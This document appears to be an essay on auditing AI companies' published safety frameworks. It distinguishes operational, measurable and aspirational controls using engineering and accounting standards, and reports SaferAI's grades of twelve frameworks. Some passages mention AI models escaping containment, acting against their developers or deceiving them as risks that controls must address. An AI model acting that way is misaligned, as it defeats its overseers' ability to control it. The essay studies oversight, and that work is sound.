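# Auditing AI safety frameworks for controls that cannot be implemented

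## What AI safety frameworks promise and what an audit checks

A safety framework is a published document in which an AI developer sets out how it will identify, assess and limit serious risks from its systems. These are mostly catastrophic risks, such as a model helping someone build a biological weapon or attack a power grid, or a system escaping its developer's control. Examples include OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework and Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy. The idea came in 2023 from METR, a non-profit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, and the first company policy followed that September.

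METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) compares the AI safety frameworks that twelve companies had published by the end of 2025. All twelve describe safeguards on how people may use their models. Eleven describe how they will protect the model's weights, the file of numbers that makes up a trained model, which a thief could copy and run. Nine set thresholds of dangerous capability. Nine state conditions for halting a model's release, and eight state conditions for halting its development.

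Most of these documents trace back to a summit in Seoul on 21 May 2024, where sixteen companies agreed to the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, a voluntary text that the British and South Korean governments had brokered. The UK government's *Historic first as companies spanning North America, Asia, Europe and Middle East* (2024) lists the companies, including Amazon, OpenAI, Zhipu.ai of China and the Technology Innovation Institute of the United Arab Emirates. Each company promised to publish a safety framework before the next summit, in France in early 2025.

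The full text, available in AGORA's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), has eight numbered paragraphs, and the second, third and fourth contain the main commitments. Companies must set thresholds at which a severe risk would be intolerable, explain how their mitigations will keep risk within those thresholds, and say what they will do if a model crosses one. They also commit "not to develop or deploy a model or system at all" if no mitigation can keep the risk within the thresholds. A closing note adds that "it should be possible to assess whether thresholds have been breached." In the fifth paragraph, the companies promise to keep investing in their ability to carry out the first four, which amounts to an admission that in 2024 they could not yet do so in full.

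Ten of the original sixteen companies, and two that joined later, had published a framework by December 2025. METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies* lists Mistral AI, Zhipu AI and Inflection AI among those that had not. The frameworks also change often. METR's *Published company policies* lists nine versions of Anthropic's policy since 2023, five of them from 2026, so anyone checking a company against its framework must first establish which version was in force.

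### If the model can do X, safeguard Y must be in place

Most frameworks center on a conditional promise, which Holden Karnofsky calls an if-then commitment in *If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction* (2024), written for the Carnegie Endowment, a think tank on international affairs. If a model turns out to have some capability X, its developer must already have safeguards Y working, and will delay the release if it needs more time. Karnofsky presents this as a way for companies and governments to prepare for dangers that do not exist yet without slowing the technology more than necessary. A developer pays for an expensive safeguard only once a model is capable enough to need it.

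METR quotes a real example, OpenAI's threshold for biological and chemical risk. A model reaches the "High" level if it can give novices meaningful help in creating a known biological or chemical threat, beyond what the tools they had in 2021 could provide. OpenAI then promises not to deploy the model until safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk. This includes both a threshold and a commitment to act on it, though the commitment depends heavily on how "sufficiently" is interpreted.

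In *A Frontier AI Risk Management Framework*, Campos, Papadatos and colleagues (2025) tried to replace such words with numbers. They borrow their method from industries like aviation and nuclear power, and start from a risk tolerance, which is the most risk an organisation says it will accept, ideally given as a probability and a severity of harm. For example, American aviation rules allow less than one catastrophic failure per billion flight hours. They then use two kinds of measurement to apply the tolerance in daily work. A key risk indicator is a stand-in for the level of a risk, such as a model's score on a capability test. A key control indicator is a stand-in for how well a mitigation works, such as how many times a month users trick a model into ignoring its restrictions.

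The paper gives a worked example, labeled as fictional. If a model scores 60% on Cybench, a set of hacking exercises, the developer must maintain security level 3, on a scale of how hard it is for different attackers to steal the model. This is supposed to keep the risk of more than $500 million in economic damage below 1% a year. (The paper has "below $500M", which must be a slip.) The 60% is the threshold on the risk indicator, level 3 is the threshold on the control indicator, and 1% a year is the tolerance.

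To write such a sentence, a developer first sets its risk tolerance. Its analysts then list the steps by which a capable model could lead to harm. For example, a criminal group obtains the model, uses it to find a flaw, and plants malware in a large company. Experts estimate the probability of each step. Campos and colleagues suggest asking a panel which hacking tasks a model would have to manage before a criminal group's probability of getting malware into an S&P 500 company rose by ten percentage points, and using those tasks as the test. The developer can use the same estimates to work out how strong security has to be once a model passes.

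Let R(k, c) be the yearly probability of the damage when the model's capability score is k and the strength of the control is c, and let T be the tolerance. R rises with k and falls with c. The control threshold for a given k is the smallest c at which R(k, c) ≤ T. Choosing any two of k, c and T determines the third. If the developer tightens T from 1% to 0.1%, it needs either better security at a score of 60% or a less capable model.

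Any real case would be more complicated than this example, because security level 3 makes theft harder but does not stop a paying customer from using the model to attack a hospital. Campos and colleagues therefore ask for separate control indicators for containment (preventing the model from being stolen or escaping on its own), deployment (limiting what users can do with it), and assurance processes (ways of showing that a model is safe even though it is capable of harm). They concede that nobody can yet estimate R well enough to prove that a given control keeps risk under the tolerance. Most company frameworks do not attempt such a proof. *Safety Frameworks and Standards* (Ziosi, Gealy and colleagues, 2025) compared five of them with international risk standards and found that companies often do not explain why they chose a threshold or what a test result implies about the likelihood and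 severity of harm.

### From voluntary promise to something auditors examine

AI safety frameworks were at first voluntary, but two jurisdictions have since written them into their rules. California requires large developers to publish one, and developers can show compliance with the European Union's AI Act by signing a code of practice that calls for one, according to *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025). Six companies, including OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, also agreed with the White House in December 2026 to hire an external auditor "to monitor model safety" by the end of that month, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*.

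What an auditor examines is controls. A control is a specific measure, technical or organisational, for keeping a stated risk within a limit. Framework text rarely comes in that shape, so somebody has to translate it. Homewood, Williams and colleagues (2025), in *Third-party compliance reviews for frontier AI safety frameworks*, show how with a mock example. They take the objective that a model's safety case (the structured argument that it poses acceptable risk) should stay accurate after release. Under it they list five controls, each of which a reviewer can mark yes or no:

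- two named staff members monitor the safety case
- the on-call engineer has a protocol for escalating incidents
- product managers have a system for sorting user feedback
- the company reviews its threat models every quarter
- the team meets about the safety case after each release

A company could get a yes on all five questions and still have a safety case that is wrong. The two monitors may not know what to look for, or the quarterly review may come two months too late. Financial auditors have long distinguished between design effectiveness, which is whether a control would achieve its aim if people carried it out as written, and operating effectiveness, which is whether people did carry it out as written over a period. Both terms appear in PCAOB's *AS 2201*, the standard that American auditors follow when they examine a listed company's internal controls over its accounts.

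A company's rule might be that its server room stays locked and only people on a short list hold a keycard. An auditor who tests the design assumes that everyone obeys the rule and asks whether an intruder could still reach the servers. The design fails if there is a second door, or if anyone in the building can log in to the machines over the network. To test the operation, the auditor checks whether people followed the rule over a set period, such as January to June. Someone may have wedged the door open during a hot week, or an employee who left in February may still have a working card. Failures of design and operation are independent and need different repairs.

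AS 2201 ranks four ways an auditor can test a control, from weakest evidence to strongest: asking staff, watching them, inspecting documents, and performing the control again. For the server room, that means asking the guard, standing by the door for an afternoon, reading the entry log, and trying a cancelled card. Asking is never enough on its own. Under the standard, a control can count as effective despite an occasional lapse.

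### Three activities that go by the name of audit

People use "audit" and "assessment" loosely for at least three kinds of work on safety frameworks, and they can easily mistake a good result in one for a good result in another. All three can apply to the same control, such as a filter that a company's framework says will block requests for help with biological weapons.

Someone grading the document checks whether that sentence is specific, gives a target for the filter, and names the person responsible. Stelling and colleagues graded twelve frameworks this way, using 65 criteria. They acknowledge that written commitments may not match what a company does, and that they scored whether a commitment was present, not how good it was. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) also covers frameworks as part of a wider grading of companies.

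Homewood and colleagues use the term "compliance review" for the separate job of checking that the company followed its document. This is mostly a test of operating effectiveness. The reviewer checks whether the filter was running on the days it should have been. Board minutes and organisation charts provide little evidence of that. Internal reports and staff interviews are better, and system logs or the reviewer's own tests are better still, but stronger evidence exposes more of the company's secrets to an outsider.

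The last step is to test whether the filter works. A tester tries to get weapons advice past it, using the patience and tricks of a real attacker. Homewood and colleagues separate compliance from adequacy review, which covers the broader question of whether a framework and the company's implementation of it are adequate to the risk.

A company can have a well-written clause about its filter and logs showing that the filter ran without interruption, even though anyone can get an answer by rephrasing a blocked request in a foreign language. Engineers also sometimes run a good safeguard that the framework never mentions. The White House's phrase about monitoring model safety does not make clear whether the new auditors will review the written clauses, confirm that the safeguards are running, or test whether they work.

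### When nobody could carry out the control

All three activities assume that a company could implement the control, but sometimes it can't. Campos and colleagues suggest one possible indicator for an assurance process, the percentage of a neural network's components that researchers can faithfully reverse-engineer. They also note that, as of early 2025, nobody had demonstrated an assurance process that gives strong guarantees for large language models. A developer can still write such a process into its framework, because the if-then form doesn't require the safeguard until the condition is met.

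A control that cannot be implemented may pass every check. A grader may give it credit for being specific. A compliance reviewer has nothing to examine until a model crosses the threshold that triggers the control. The accountants' test of design is of limited help because they assess what a control would achieve if people with the necessary competence operated it, and a perfect lie detector for AI models would do very well under that assumption. In their test of operation, accountants do check whether the person in charge has that competence, but they can only test a control that is already operating.

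When a safety framework lists a control that nobody could carry out, the entry can be read in three ways. Read literally, it is the strictest promise in the document. Campos and colleagues hold that a developer that cannot reach the required control threshold must put development on hold until it can, and the Seoul signatories accepted much the same thing, so an impossible control would ban any model past the threshold. There is some reason to doubt that companies would honor such a ban. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) reports that, according to the reviewers behind the 2026 index, Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had weakened or dropped earlier commitments to pause at danger thresholds. The entry may therefore be a promise the company will drop when it becomes expensive. A more charitable reading is that it is a research goal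 listed under the wrong heading, and Campos and colleagues do ask developers for credible plans to build assurance processes that do not exist yet. Each reading calls for a very different response from an auditor or a regulator, but the same text can fit all three.

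## Criteria for telling operational, measurable and aspirational controls apart

An auditor sorting the controls in a safety framework can borrow most of the method from engineers and accountants, who have long had to deal with promises that nobody can check. Three especially useful standards cover how committees should draft international standards, how engineers should write system requirements, and when accountants may agree to check something other than a company's accounts. None was written with AI in mind, and each has a gap that matters for safety frameworks.

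### What the standards ask for

*ISO/IEC Directives, Part 2* (2018), the rulebook for committees drafting standards at the two main international technical standards bodies, defines a requirement as "objectively verifiable criteria" from which nobody may deviate and still claim to conform. It states that "Only those requirements that can be verified shall be included." Drafters may not write "sufficiently strong" or "of adequate strength", because these phrases are subjective. They may specify how long a product lasts only if a known test can verify the figure reasonably quickly, and a manufacturer's guarantee cannot replace that test. Under these rules, a committee would have to remove OpenAI's promise to wait until its safeguards "sufficiently minimize" a risk.

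The rulebook also uses "shall" for a requirement, "should" for a recommendation and "may" for a permission. NASA's *How to Write a Good Requirement*, a checklist for engineers, has a similar convention, in which "will" states a fact or declares a purpose. By that convention, a company that writes "we will strengthen our safeguards" has only declared a purpose. According to *ReqSeek* (2026), a paper on software that finds requirements in long documents, even a sentence containing "shall" is a requirement only if it states an obligation that someone can verify, so "The company shall take safety seriously" does not qualify.

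The verifiability rule is better used to decide which entries in an AI company's framework count as requirements than to decide which to delete. Entries that fail the rule can go under a heading such as "goals", so that nobody mistakes them for safeguards. Deleting them would remove important information. For example, no accepted test can yet rule out that a model is deceiving its developer, so a company would have to delete a promise to release only honest models, and readers might never learn that it worries about deception.

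The main standard for engineers who write requirements, ISO/IEC/IEEE 29148 (2018), lists nine properties that a single requirement should have. *ImReq* (Inthongsuk, Balee et al., 2026) summarizes them as appropriate, complete, conforming, correct, feasible, necessary, singular, unambiguous and verifiable. A requirement is unambiguous if it allows only one interpretation. It is verifiable if someone can confirm that it has been met by inspection, analysis, demonstration or test, and feasible if people can achieve it within technical, cost and schedule limits at acceptable risk.

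Some accounts of the list, including *UOOR* (2025), a paper on software requirements, add "traceable", but it is not one of the nine. ISO/IEC/IEEE define traceability separately, as a record of where each requirement comes from and which lower-level requirements follow from it. Traceability depends on the company's records, so careful wording cannot provide it. For a filter against weapons requests, the record would link the filter to the risk it is meant to reduce and to the engineers' specifications for building it.

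INCOSE's *Guide to Writing Requirements V4* (2023), from the professional body for systems engineers, lists the same nine properties and gives a reason for some of them. A requirement has to be feasible, verifiable, unambiguous and complete because it belongs to "a fair agreement to meet an obligation". A supplier who reads an impossible clause in a draft contract can refuse to sign. A voluntary safety framework has no such supplier, because the company that writes the promise also has to keep it, and often nobody outside the company asks how it will.

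Inthongsuk and colleagues built a tool that uses a language model to check requirements against the nine properties. Nobody can tell from a sentence alone whether a requirement is correct, necessary or feasible, so the tool marks these three properties as undetermined unless the user also supplies documents about the project. People who grade safety frameworks from the published text face the same limit. They can see that a clause is ambiguous, but they can't tell whether anyone could carry it out without knowing something about the company and the state of the technology.

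IAASB's *ISAE 3000 (Revised)* (2013) is the accountants' standard for assurance work on anything other than historical financial information. The accountant measures something against "criteria", which in a compliance review are the framework's controls. Criteria must be relevant, complete, reliable, neutral and understandable. Reliable criteria let different practitioners ("similarly qualified practitioners" in the wording of ICAEW, a British accountants' body) reach reasonably consistent results in similar circumstances. An auditor can easily test a control's reliability by having two colleagues separately assess the same clause against the same evidence.

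The IAASB rules out "vague descriptions of expectations" as criteria. An accountant who finds the criteria unsuitable and cannot get them changed must decline the work as an assurance engagement unless the law requires it, but may still take on any part of the subject that has suitable criteria. This sanction is stronger than any in the engineers' rules, because a company with a vague framework could find that no accountant will give an opinion on it.

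Two features of ISAE 3000 limit how well it screens out vague or impossible controls. Accountants presume that criteria in a law or regulation are suitable unless something indicates otherwise, so a vague phrase may receive less scrutiny once a legislature has copied it. The standard's five characteristics of suitable criteria also leave out whether the company can meet them. An impossible control could therefore be a suitable criterion, because any two auditors would agree that the company had not met it.

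### Seven questions for a control

The questions in this table combine the three standards with guidance from NASA and INCOSE. None of these organisations has published or endorsed the set.

| Question | Closest existing rule |
|---|---|
| Who acts, and how? | INCOSE: make the responsible party the subject of the sentence |
| What triggers the control? | ISO/IEC/IEEE: a condition is a measurable attribute that shows when a requirement applies |
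| What measure and threshold apply? | ISO/IEC: include only requirements that someone can verify |
| Can the bound party do it now? | ISO/IEC/IEEE: a requirement should be feasible |
| What evidence could an outsider inspect? | IAASB: the accountant must expect to obtain the evidence needed |
| Which risk does it answer? | ISO/IEC/IEEE: trace each requirement upward to its source |
| What follows if it fails? | NASA: specify the required response to undesired events |

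A control is operational if there are good answers to the questions of who must act, what triggers the action and whether they can do it now. It is measurable if there are good answers to the questions of what is measured and what the evidence is. The remaining two questions, which risk the control addresses and what happens if it fails, don't determine either property, and a company can run a control perfectly for years without anyone noticing that it addresses no risk.

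Requiring a clause to specify how a control is carried out could conflict with another principle in the ISO/IEC rulebook, that drafters should state the performance they want and leave the design open where possible. For example, a requirement for a table should specify how much force it must withstand without tipping or breaking, rather than call for four wooden legs. The rulebook makes an exception for fields such as pressure vessels, where inspectors need to check the manufacturing process as well as the finished product. AI safety is probably similar to these fields. If a good test of the result exists, the clause can leave the method to the engineers. Otherwise, it has to describe what people do in enough detail for an employee to know how to start.

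For an if-then commitment, an auditor should ask whether the company could put the safeguard in place if the trigger were met today. If it couldn't, the commitment may still be worth having, provided the company says so in the framework and names someone responsible for closing the gap.

INCOSE's definition of feasible includes cost and schedule, which would let a company describe any expensive control as infeasible. A narrower test suits safety frameworks better. If a company has the engineers and money for a control but skips it to avoid delaying a launch, the control is feasible and the company has chosen not to carry it out. The legal and ethical limits in INCOSE's definition are closer to real inability. Anyone who records a control as infeasible should also record which limit prevents it.

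A reviewer can test whether a control is aspirational by trying to describe a specific breach of it, such as an alert that sat unread from Friday to Tuesday. If the reviewer cannot describe any conduct that everyone would recognise as a breach, the control is only a statement of intent or hope.

### Operational and measurable are independent

A control can have either property without the other. The examples below are invented.

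| | Measurable | Not measurable |
|---|---|---|
| **Operational** | The on-call engineer reviews each alert from the weapons filter within 24 hours and logs the decision. | Before each release, the head of safety weighs the test results with due care. |
| **Not operational** | The model answers fewer than ten of the 1,000 weapons requests in the monthly test. | The company aspires to lead the industry in safe deployment. |

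The engineer has a task and a deadline, and anyone with access to the log can compare the times. The head of safety also has a task she can carry out today, and she has clearly broken the rule if she never opens the file, so the rule isn't aspirational. But if she reads for ten minutes and approves the release, no record can show whether that was due care.

The monthly test has the opposite problem. An auditor can tell when the company misses the target, but the company hasn't given anyone a task to address it. The clause about leading the industry has neither a task nor a test, and a company could claim that almost any behavior is consistent with it.

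Infeasible controls are easiest to miss when they include a number. Suppose a company adopted the reverse-engineering indicator from Campos and colleagues and promised that its interpretability team would faithfully reverse-engineer 95% of a model's components before release. If researchers could agree on how to score "faithfully", the promise would be measurable, and it would probably look like the most rigorous line in the document. But no developer has shown that it can do this, so the control would not be operational.

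### Infeasible, or just unfinished?

People call controls unworkable for several reasons, and the remedy depends on the reason. A company might worry, for example, that an employee will copy its model's weights.

A company's framework might require "suitable access controls". That clause is unspecified, so nobody can judge whether it is feasible until someone says which controls it means. Or the company might promise that from March, two employees must approve each export of the weights. If it is February and nobody has installed the software, the control just hasn't been implemented yet, and the company needs a few weeks of ordinary engineering. ISAE 3000 makes a related distinction for the internal controls behind reported information, where accountants check whether a control's design is sound separately from whether the company has put it in place.

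The company might also tell its staff never to mention security arrangements to their families. Most of them could obey, but an outsider couldn't check whether they did, so the control is unverifiable. The two-person approval might work every time while a second copy of the weights sits on a backup server that any engineer can read. In that case the control is ineffective because its design has failed, and the company has to change the design.

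Suppose, finally, that the framework requires the company to check each engineer against the secret counter-intelligence files of several governments. A private company has no power to open those files, and more time or clearer wording would not give it that power. This control is infeasible for the company, although a government might be able to carry it out. Infeasibility is always relative to a particular party and date. (Controls that the company cannot carry out, for want of techniques or powers, get fuller treatment later.)

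A control can have several of these faults at once, but a vague control is hardly ever infeasible, because the company can always find some action that satisfies it. This gives drafters an incentive to be vague. If a regulator tells a company to remove every control that it cannot carry out, the easiest response is to replace "the security team shall stop any theft by a foreign state" with "the company shall take reasonable steps against theft". The second version is feasible but may require nothing. An auditor who asks only about feasibility would record the change as an improvement, so auditors also have to ask about the measure and the evidence.

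### Working through "appropriate safeguards may be applied"

Vague clauses tend to have several faults at once. For example, a passage on biological risk in a company's framework might contain the sentence "appropriate safeguards may be applied."

The sentence doesn't specify who must apply the safeguard, so anyone or no one could be responsible for it. The safeguard itself could be a filter, an identity check for customers or a paragraph in the terms of service. INCOSE asks writers to use the active voice because naming the actor forces them to decide who is responsible.

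The control also lacks a trigger, and adding one would not be enough. "May" only permits action, so the company could still do nothing after a model passed a danger threshold. "Appropriate" has no defined measure, and NASA and INCOSE both list it as a word to avoid.

The clause fully meets the present-ability criterion, but only because the company can comply today by doing nothing. An outsider who asked for evidence might receive extensive documentation of the company's filters, but would have nothing to compare it with. The clause doesn't identify a particular risk, so readers have to guess from the surrounding passage whether the safeguards are meant to stop amateurs seeking instructions or thieves seeking the model weights. The criterion about what follows a failure doesn't apply, because the company cannot breach the clause.

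Engineers have a standard sentence pattern that helps with the repair. *ReqBrain* (2025), a paper on using language models to draft requirements, gives it as condition, subject, action, object and constraint, following the 29148 standard. A version of the clause built on that pattern might read:

> If a model scores 60% or higher on the company's pathogen test, the head of safeguards shall run a filter on each public version of the model. The filter shall block at least 95% of a new set of 2,000 weapons requests, which an outside tester draws each month and keeps secret from the company. If the filter blocks fewer, the head of safeguards shall close public access to the model within 24 hours and keep it closed until the filter passes a new test. Each month, the tester shall send the results to the auditor, and the head of safeguards shall send the access log. This control addresses risk 3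 in the company's register, that a novice obtains useful help with a known pathogen. This version is dated 1 December 2026 and is due for review by 1 June 2027.

The company would fail this clause if the filter blocked only 93% of the requests in March, if the model was still online two days after a failed test, or if the access log for April was missing. An auditor could establish any of these without asking whether the safeguards were appropriate.

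The company can find out whether the clause is feasible by running the filter on a trial set before it publishes anything. The filter's true block rate needs to be somewhat above 95% to pass reliably. A filter that blocks exactly 95% of such requests would fail almost half of the monthly tests by chance, because the score varies by about half a percentage point in either direction between samples of 2,000. A filter with a true rate of 96% would fail only about one test in a hundred. A filter that blocked everything would also pass, but the company has commercial reasons to avoid that.

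These numbers are invented for illustration, and a real auditor should not supply them. Inthongsuk and colleagues don't let their tool add any figure or condition that the original requirement lacks, because a polished rewrite can easily commit people to something they never agreed to. The developer has to get the 60% and the 95% from its own risk analysis. NASA suggests challenging such a figure by asking what the worst outcome could be if the tolerance doubled. Here, doubling it would let through up to 200 of the 2,000 requests instead of 100. If nobody at the company can explain why 100 is acceptable and 200 isn't, the threshold is probably a guess.

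### Can precise text fix the wrong control?

The rewritten clause might still be a mistake. If attackers switched from single requests to spreading their questions over long conversations, with each message harmless by itself, the filter would still pass its monthly test. The company would keep paying for it and the auditor would keep approving it, while the engineers who noticed the new attack struggled to get time for a control that no document required. A vaguer clause would at least have left them free to respond. This objection is strongest in a young field, where the people writing the text will know more a year later, and where dropping a published control can look like a retreat even when something better replaces it.

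Writing the clause around performance, as the ISO/IEC advice about tables recommends, solves part of the problem. A requirement to "block at least 95% of requests" still applies if the company changes its filter, and the tester can add long conversations to the sample if the clause allows it. But performance wording only helps if the company has chosen the right thing to measure.

The better reply is to write a dated specification with a procedure for revising it. NASA tells engineers who lack a final figure to write down their best estimate and mark it "To Be Resolved", along with their reasons, what must happen before the figure can be settled, who is responsible and by when. Standards bodies do something similar with whole documents. ISO/IEC can publish a provisional Technical Specification where a subject is still developing, and even a full standard has a limited life. ISO/IEC/IEEE 29148,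 for example, replaced a 2011 edition and has been marked for revision since February 2026.

Engineers can test a control against a provisional target now and revise the target later, whereas vague wording gives them nothing to fail in the meantime and teaches the company less. If a filter misses its 95% target in three months out of six, its owners learn something about the filter or the target. Vague wording doesn't seem to save companies much redrafting either, judging by how often Anthropic has revised its policy.

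Allowing revisions opens another loophole, because a company could raise a threshold shortly before its new model crosses it. Engineers guard against quiet changes with a baseline, a version that they formally approve and fix at a given time. A safety framework could similarly require that the version in force when a model's testing begins apply to that model until its release, and that the company publish its reasons for any later change. The company could still weaken its framework for the next model, but outsiders could see when it did so and compare the two versions.

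A dated estimate works when people know what to measure and are unsure only of the value. It helps much less with the reverse-engineering target, where nobody knows whether the right figure is 50% or 99%, or whether the percentage is related to the danger at all. Writing "95%, to be resolved by June" would make a research question look like a safeguard. The company would do better to list the work as a research goal, with an owner and a date for reporting progress, and to rely on some other control in the meantime.

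## What gradings of published frameworks have found

SaferAI, a non-profit that specialises in AI risk management, has graded companies' frameworks against criteria that overlap with these. Its researchers, Stelling and colleagues, scored the frameworks that twelve companies had in force in October 2025, using 65 criteria for each. The criteria come from a risk management scheme by Campos, Papadatos and colleagues, which three of the study's four authors had helped to write.

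The scores were low, with a median of 18%. Anthropic scored highest at 34%, and Cohere, which builds language models for businesses, scored lowest at 8%. A company that matched the best practice among its peers on every criterion would still score only 54%.

### How SaferAI reached its marks

A company gets a mark of 0% on a subject its framework never mentions, 10% for a bare mention, 25% for a partial treatment, 50% for an adequate one with important gaps, and 75%, 90% or 100% for increasing detail and rigor. Discretionary wording lowers the mark, so a company that says it "may" bring in outside testers gets a lower mark than one that promises to.

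One researcher marked the criteria on identifying, analysing and treating risks, and another marked those on governance. Two colleagues then reviewed the marks, and the group revised them until little disagreement remained. This is a reasonable way to mark twelve companies consistently, but it doesn't show that outsiders using the same rubric would give the same marks, which an accountant would want to know before relying on a criterion. The marks have also changed between versions of the study, although both cover the frameworks available in October 2025. Meta led on risk analysis with 30% in an earlier version, while OpenAI leads with 28% in the current one and Meta has 27%. Differences of two or three points between companies therefore probably mean very little.

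The marks are combined in a series of weighted averages. Amazon, for example, got 90% for defining its security measures precisely, in nearly three pages that even name encryption standards, and 50% for evidence that the measures are strong enough. With weights of 60% and 40%, that comes to 74%, the best security mark in the study. But Amazon got only 25% for its safeguards against misuse and 10% for assurance processes, which lowers its average for mitigation measures to 38%. Combined with 8% for monitoring, that gives 23% for risk treatment. Risk treatment is one of four equally weighted parts of the assessment, and Amazon's overall score is 18%.

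| Company | Identifying risks | Analysing risks | Treating risks | Governance | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 26% | 21% | 41% | 49% | 34% |
| OpenAI | 32% | 28% | 38% | 35% | 33% |
| G42 | 17% | 18% | 24% | 38% | 24% |
| Meta | 23% | 27% | 20% | 15% | 21% |
| Google DeepMind | 22% | 21% | 27% | 12% | 20% |
| Microsoft | 7% | 13% | 28% | 25% | 18% |
| Amazon | 11% | 16% | 23% | 21% | 18% |
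| xAI | 22% | 21% | 5% | 16% | 16% |
| Nvidia | 14% | 11% | 14% | 23% | 16% |
| Magic | 12% | 14% | 8% | 10% | 11% |
| Naver | 7% | 7% | 8% | 18% | 10% |
| Cohere | 7% | 5% | 12% | 7% | 8% |
| *Median* | 16% | 17% | 21% | 20% | 18% |
| *Best practice on every criterion* | 47% | 39% | 54% | 75% | 54% |

Stelling and colleagues think the gap between the last two rows may help explain why companies fall short. In governance, the median score is 20%, while the best available practice would score 75%. Banks and nuclear plants have long had risk committees and internal auditors, so an AI company without them has probably just not adopted them. In risk analysis, even the best available practice scores only 39%, and the methods needed to score higher may not exist yet.

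That is plausible, but the last row measures what companies have been willing to write, and nobody knows how much of it they do. On 16 of the 65 criteria, the best mark went to a company other than the five leaders in model capabilities (Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, xAI and Meta). Stelling and colleagues acknowledge that such companies may find ambitious promises easier to publish because they face less pressure to keep them.

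### Where the controls fall short

Six of the criteria relate most directly to whether a company could carry out its controls and whether anyone could check them. The right-hand column shows each criterion's share of the total mark, calculated by multiplying SaferAI's weights.

| Criterion | Best mark | Share of total |
|---|---|---|
| Risk tolerance as a probability times a severity | 0% (all twelve) | 2.3% |
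| Measurable thresholds for safeguards against misuse | 10% (Anthropic, OpenAI) | 0.9% |
| Evidence that security measures meet their thresholds | 50% (Amazon) | 1.75% |
| Evidence that misuse safeguards meet their thresholds | 25% (six companies) | 1.75% |
| Credible plan for developing assurance processes | 25% (four companies) | 1.5% |
| Policy of halting development if safeguards fall short | 50% (four companies) | 3.25% |

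No company scored anything for stating its risk tolerance as a probability and a severity. OpenAI counts a harm as severe if it kills or gravely injures thousands of people or causes hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage, but it doesn't state the highest probability of such a harm it would accept. A company could write "below 1% a year" without any new science, but it cannot yet show that a given model stays under that figure, so it has a reason to leave the figure out. The method of Campos and colleagues requires a tolerance to work out how strong a safeguard has to be.

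Ten companies scored 0% for measurable misuse safeguards, a criterion that calls for commitments such as keeping the success rate of jailbreaks (prompts that trick a model into ignoring its restrictions) to no more than 1%. These scores are harder to excuse because a developer can already run its filter against test prompts and publish the rate it intends to maintain. People would dispute the figure, since test prompts may not resemble real attacks, but an auditor could check it.

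Companies score better on security. Google DeepMind scored 50% for measurable security thresholds because it cites a scale of security levels from RAND, an American research institute. Stelling and colleagues suggest that security teams can draw on established practice that people working on misuse safeguards lack, which may explain much of the difference.

The graders define evidence as a reason to believe, before a model crosses a danger threshold, that the planned safeguard will be strong enough. Amazon earned its 50% by using formal methods (mathematical proofs that software meets its specification) on some security-critical components. The six companies that scored 25% for misuse safeguards did so mostly by saying they would test them. Testing is a sensible control, but a plan to test a safeguard later doesn't give a reason to believe it will work.

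Mitigations for loss of control, where a model acts against its developer's wishes, scored lowest, with a median of 6%. Anthropic and Google DeepMind offered research goals. Anthropic undertook to develop "an affirmative case" for safety but gave no road map, and Google DeepMind wrote that it was "actively researching approaches". The graders were arguably too generous in giving OpenAI 50% for evidence that its assurance processes would work. OpenAI had listed properties that would make a misaligned model acceptable, such as being unable to carry out tasks autonomously, but the list isn't evidence that OpenAI can establish that a model has them.

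### Discretion at the moment of decision

Companies tend to reserve discretion for situations where a control would work against their interests. Stelling and colleagues found phrases such as "may consider" and "as appropriate" in most of the commitments to pause. xAI wrote that it "may temporarily fully shut down the relevant system" if the risks are "material and unjustifiable". OpenAI leaves all final decisions to its leadership, "including accepting residual risks". Both companies still tied with Anthropic and Meta for the highest pause policy score, 50%.

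Two companies revised their frameworks during the grading, and both gave themselves more discretion. In February 2025, xAI promised to notify law enforcement immediately in an emergency and to let outside red teams (people who attack a system to find its weaknesses) test its safeguards. By August, it said only that it "may notify" the authorities, and it had dropped the commitment to outside testing of safeguards. Google DeepMind had set one threshold at a substantial acceleration of AI research, such as twice the 2020–2024 rate. Its next version kept the word "substantially" but dropped the figure and the dates. These changes lowered both companies' marks.

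Some safeguards also depend on what competitors do. The Anthropic policy that SaferAI graded allowed the company to lower its required safeguards if another developer reached the same dangerous capabilities without equivalent ones, because Anthropic would then add little to the risk. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, has pointed out that fixed thresholds could put a careful company at a disadvantage when others go ahead with weaker safeguards. But an auditor cannot tell from Anthropic's records alone whether a safeguard with such an exception is still in force, because the answer depends on another company's models and security.

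Stelling and colleagues don't assume bad faith when a company loosens a commitment. The company may have learned that its first threshold was in the wrong place, or it may be doing more internally than it now writes down. Flexible wording makes sense if frameworks exist mainly to help companies learn how to manage new risks. It makes much less sense if outsiders are supposed to hold companies to the text, and two jurisdictions now attach legal duties to it. Even if frameworks are mainly for learning, a company can explain why it loosened a commitment, and neither xAI nor Google DeepMind gave a clear justification.

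### How much the weights matter

These weaknesses have little effect on the totals because the six criteria in the table above together make up only about 11% of a company's mark. A company would gain less than one percentage point by going from no measurable thresholds for its misuse safeguards to a complete set, compared with two and a half points for giving a board committee oversight of risk decisions.

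SaferAI graded version 2.2 of Anthropic's policy, which contained a commitment to pause training. On 24 February 2026, Anthropic replaced it with a version that no longer commits the company to pausing unilaterally, as GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* and Stelling and colleagues describe. If this change cut Anthropic's mark for its pause policy from 50% to zero and nothing else changed, its total would fall from 34% to 33%, roughly level with OpenAI. A reader who saw only the totals would hardly notice that Anthropic had given up the central promise of an if-then framework.

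The other gradings also cover older texts: xAI's framework of August 2025 and the third version of Google DeepMind's, from September 2025. According to the Future of Life Institute, both companies, along with Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta, had published or updated fuller frameworks by June 2026 as American and European compliance deadlines approached. SaferAI updated its ratings as of July 2026. The percentages above apply to the 2025 texts and don't measure what these companies promise now.

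### Feasibility as a separate grade

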